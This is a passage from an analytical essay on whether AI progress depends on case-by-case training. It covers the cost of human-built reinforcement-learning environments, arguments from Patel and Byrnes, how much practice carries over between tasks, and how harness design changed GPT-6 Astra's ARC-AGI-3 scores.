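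Mercor's accounts are a better guide to the amount of hand work. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop foundation models. These figures come from a document obtained by The Information and described by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About two-thirds of the revenue went to the contractors who did the work. If they earned $100 an hour on average, which is only a guess, that would pay for about four million hours, or roughly 4,000 people working full time for those six months. The total across all vendors would be higher, since Mercor is one of dozens.

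Computing still costs far more. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, though this includes running Claude for customers. Spending therefore looks roughly as Sutton would have expected, with most of it going to computing. But a cheaper input can still hold up progress. Barber and Denain call the supply of good tasks a key bottleneck, because a laboratory that trains on bad ones wastes its computing.

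### Is this long-tail engineering under another name?

Patel had explained his objection to giving models special practice in Excel more fully in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), two months before he raised it with Amodei. He argued that if models won't soon learn on the job, human-level AI isn't close, because people don't have to practice with every program they might use.

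Patel illustrated this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel agreed, but doubted it would be worth doing. The training would have to suit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the next small task would need its own data and training, whereas an employee can learn many such tasks from brief explanations.

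Patel accepted that teaching a model once to use a browser is more efficient than having every copy learn separately. His argument is about the part of a job that is specific to one company. That part looks like a long tail of skills, each of which matters to few people, though most jobs require many of them.

Some people reply that laboratories only need to train an automated AI researcher, which could then discover a better way to learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has defeated people for decades. But people have built chess programs that play far better than they do, so his argument isn't decisive. He also asks why a laboratory with this plan would bother to teach its models PowerPoint. An obvious reason is that customers pay for it. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's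 *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A laboratory that expected much better learning methods in three years would still want that income now. Its purchases of special practice show that current models benefit from it, but reveal little about what the laboratory expects later.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that no existing general algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years with videos, books and virtual worlds, practise for 30 hours in a real car, and then drive as well as a person. He includes the 18 years, rather than comparing only the 30 hours with a driverless car's training data, because a teenager learning to drive already has years of experience of the world. If such an algorithm existed, he thinks, somebody would have used it instead of doing what Waymo and Tesla did.

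Byrnes's opponent in the debate partly disagreed, and gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing reinforcement learning method could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied real driving. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer, so Waymo may have avoided this approach only because the hardware wouldn't fit in a car. Byrnes rejects that explanation, and neither of them has an experiment to settle the disagreement.

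### Enough variety to become general

In June 2025, Mechanize's founders gave the most developed reply to this kind of argument in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They accepted that models trained on a few narrow environments did badly outside them. But, like Amodei, they compared this with the history of language models, which developers usually had to adapt to each task before OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 learned from so much varied text that it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples, sometimes better than a specially adapted model. The founders expect reinforcement learning to produce similarly adaptable models once developers train on thousands of varied environments.

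They estimated how much practice this would take. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, the problems would take a person about six years of nonstop work. Training with a thousand times as much computing, comparable to what laboratories spend on general training, would require something like 10,000 years' worth of tasks.

People probably couldn't make that many tasks by hand at current prices. If each task would take a person eight hours, 10,000 years of continuous work is about 11 million tasks, which would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion at the prices Barber and Denain heard. Barnett and colleagues therefore proposed *replication training*, in which a model has to reproduce existing software from a detailed specification. A checker can run both programs and compare what they do. A vast amount of software already exists,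 just as a vast amount of text existed before anyone trained a language model. People would still have to write thorough tests. Barnett and colleagues also doubted that such training would teach management or planning outside software.

This forecast comes from people who sell reinforcement learning environments. Patel objects that developers base their confidence on text prediction, where error fell predictably as computing grew by many orders of magnitude, while no comparable trend is public for reinforcement learning. He cites Ord's estimate, based on a few published charts, that reinforcement learning would need a million times as much computing for a gain like the one between two GPT generations.

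### Does practice carry over?

The most direct way to test whether practice on forty programs helps a model with a forty-first would be to compare two copies of the model, only one of which had practised on the forty. Laboratories have little reason to publish the result for their best models, since rivals could use it to decide which environments to buy.

The buyers' preferences suggest that practice on some tasks carries over to other abilities better than practice on others. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but help less with other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. A researcher wanted tasks that draw on shared skills rather than unrelated ones. These are impressions from people in the business rather than measurements.

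The reasoning model o1 provides somewhat better evidence. Barber and Denain say that OpenAI trained it on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. If those were the only problems it was trained on, its large improvement on rare ciphers and odd sorting tasks must have carried over from them. But those puzzles are fairly close to mathematics and code, and much further from a care home lawsuit.

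Games can test models on less familiar material. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. The model could still have learned a good deal from writing about the first game. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, removes more of that help. Its two-dimensional puzzle games come without instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. Models can practise on 25 public games, but the main results come from unpublished ones.

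### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unpublished games with one harness and 99.9% with another. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives results for several levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
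|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The main difference is what the model can remember. OpenAI had examined the official harness two months earlier, after GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

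The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning, which saves money because the model doesn't have to repeat it. When the record gets too long, the harness uses *compaction*, which replaces the record with a shorter version that preserves what the model has learned. OpenAI uses both features in its own products.

Since the network was identical in both tests, it must already have been able to work out nearly all the games. But a model's network doesn't change while it plays, so whatever it learns about a new game exists only in the text it has produced so far. If the harness deletes that text, the model loses what it learned. Its score therefore depends on both the network and the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the first.

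Harness engineering can't explain the whole result. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. OpenAI's two settings raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, which seem to be easier for Sol than the unpublished ones. Even with the better memory those settings provided, Sol scored lower than Astra did with the standard harness's poor memory.

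These settings are also a poor example of case-by-case engineering. People designed them for long conversations and programming in general, without having to describe a puzzle game. They seem closer to convolution in image recognition, which people also designed and which helps with many cases at once. ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep reporting the standard score, because using the same harness for every company allows a fair comparison between models. The other harness seems fairer in one respect for comparing models with people, since the human players could remember what they had been thinking.

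Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If this held up on unpublished games, an older model would have had nearly all the necessary ability too. But the company was testing its own product, and a developer could adjust a harness to the public games.

Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, which is good evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they lack the complexity of the real world. We also don't know how many similar games OpenAI used in training.

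### Can models do the hand work themselves?

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra did the case-by-case engineering itself. It wrote one program to find routes, added others for combat and for predicting where patrols would go, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

The same could happen to much of the labour behind frontier models, since copying a website, inventing tasks and writing a checker are all done on a computer. ChinaTalk suggests that a lab that waits long enough might as well have GPT-6 Astra build a slide-making environment instead of buying one. Quality is a problem, at least for now. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many builders used AI to copy websites, and that the results were too buggy to train on.

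AI companies are counting on this kind of automation. After a close reading of Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, according to SemiAnalysis.

Mint reports, citing Anthropic's prospectus, that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures are hard to reconcile. If all contributions were about the same size, engineers would have personally written the remaining 10%, which is 4.5 times as much code per day as in 2024. More likely, Claude's contributions are larger, or engineers also use AI for the code that counts as theirs.

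Neither number measures how much faster research has become. A model can write long programs where a person would have written short ones, and more code isn't necessarily more useful. Engineers also have to decide what to try, then wait for experiments to finish, the kind of slow step that worried Karnofsky. If writing code took half of a project's time in 2024, writing it 45 times as fast would make the whole project slightly less than twice as fast.

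GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points more on Epoch AI's capabilities index than GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier. That is close to the 14 points a year that has been typical since September 2024. Over roughly the same period, the amount of code per engineer rose sharply, at least at Anthropic, but the best models did not improve correspondingly faster. This is a good reason not to read "45 times as much code" as anything like 45 times as much progress, although automation may still have had an effect if each further point became harder to gain.

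Demand for human experts hasn't fallen yet either. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year before. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), its chief executive, Foody, claims that better models increase the demand for specialised knowledge and that every job will need its own agents, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Mercor is also automating some of its own work. *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, though that comparison appears to leave out its contractors.

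Barber and Denain describe a shift in the kind of work people do, from mathematics and simple bug fixes towards office work and longer software projects. We would expect this if each new model needs less help with old skills and people move on to harder ones.

### What agents would still have to find out

If agents could build a good environment for any program in an hour, the work would still be case by case, because someone or something would have to choose each case, build its environment and check the result. But an agent could do thousands of cases at once, so customers might not notice much difference between this and a general learner. Patel's objection to a separate training process for macrophages would be much weaker if that process cost a few dollars.

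The agent would still need slides on which a biologist had marked the macrophages. It could write the training program by itself, but it couldn't work out from the program how this laboratory's stain changes the look of a cell. Nor could it work out how a company's best client likes its reports, or which of two conflicting rules the company's lawyers follow. An environment is useful only if its scores match what people who do the real job would accept.

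Developers also have to discover which cases are missing. If automation made each skill a hundred times cheaper to teach, the same budget would buy two more nines in the 1/k² example, but the rarest of the new skills would come up 10,000 times less often than the rarest of the old ones. Cheaper labour doesn't make these cases appear any sooner, so a developer has to wait for them to come up in use, as Waymo does with its fleet, or think of them in advance.

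Software agents can collect that experience quickly, because millions of people use them and many of the agents' mistakes leave a record. Robots collect it much more slowly. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* reports that the largest open collection of robots performing tasks contains only 3,500 hours of demonstrations. Simulation works for some skills, and the company Figure used it to teach a humanoid robot to walk. For housework, start-ups are filming people scrubbing toilets and wiping counters. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls the shortage of data a "chicken-and-egg problem" because robots would collect the best data by doing useful work, but they need a lot of data before anyone will give them that work.
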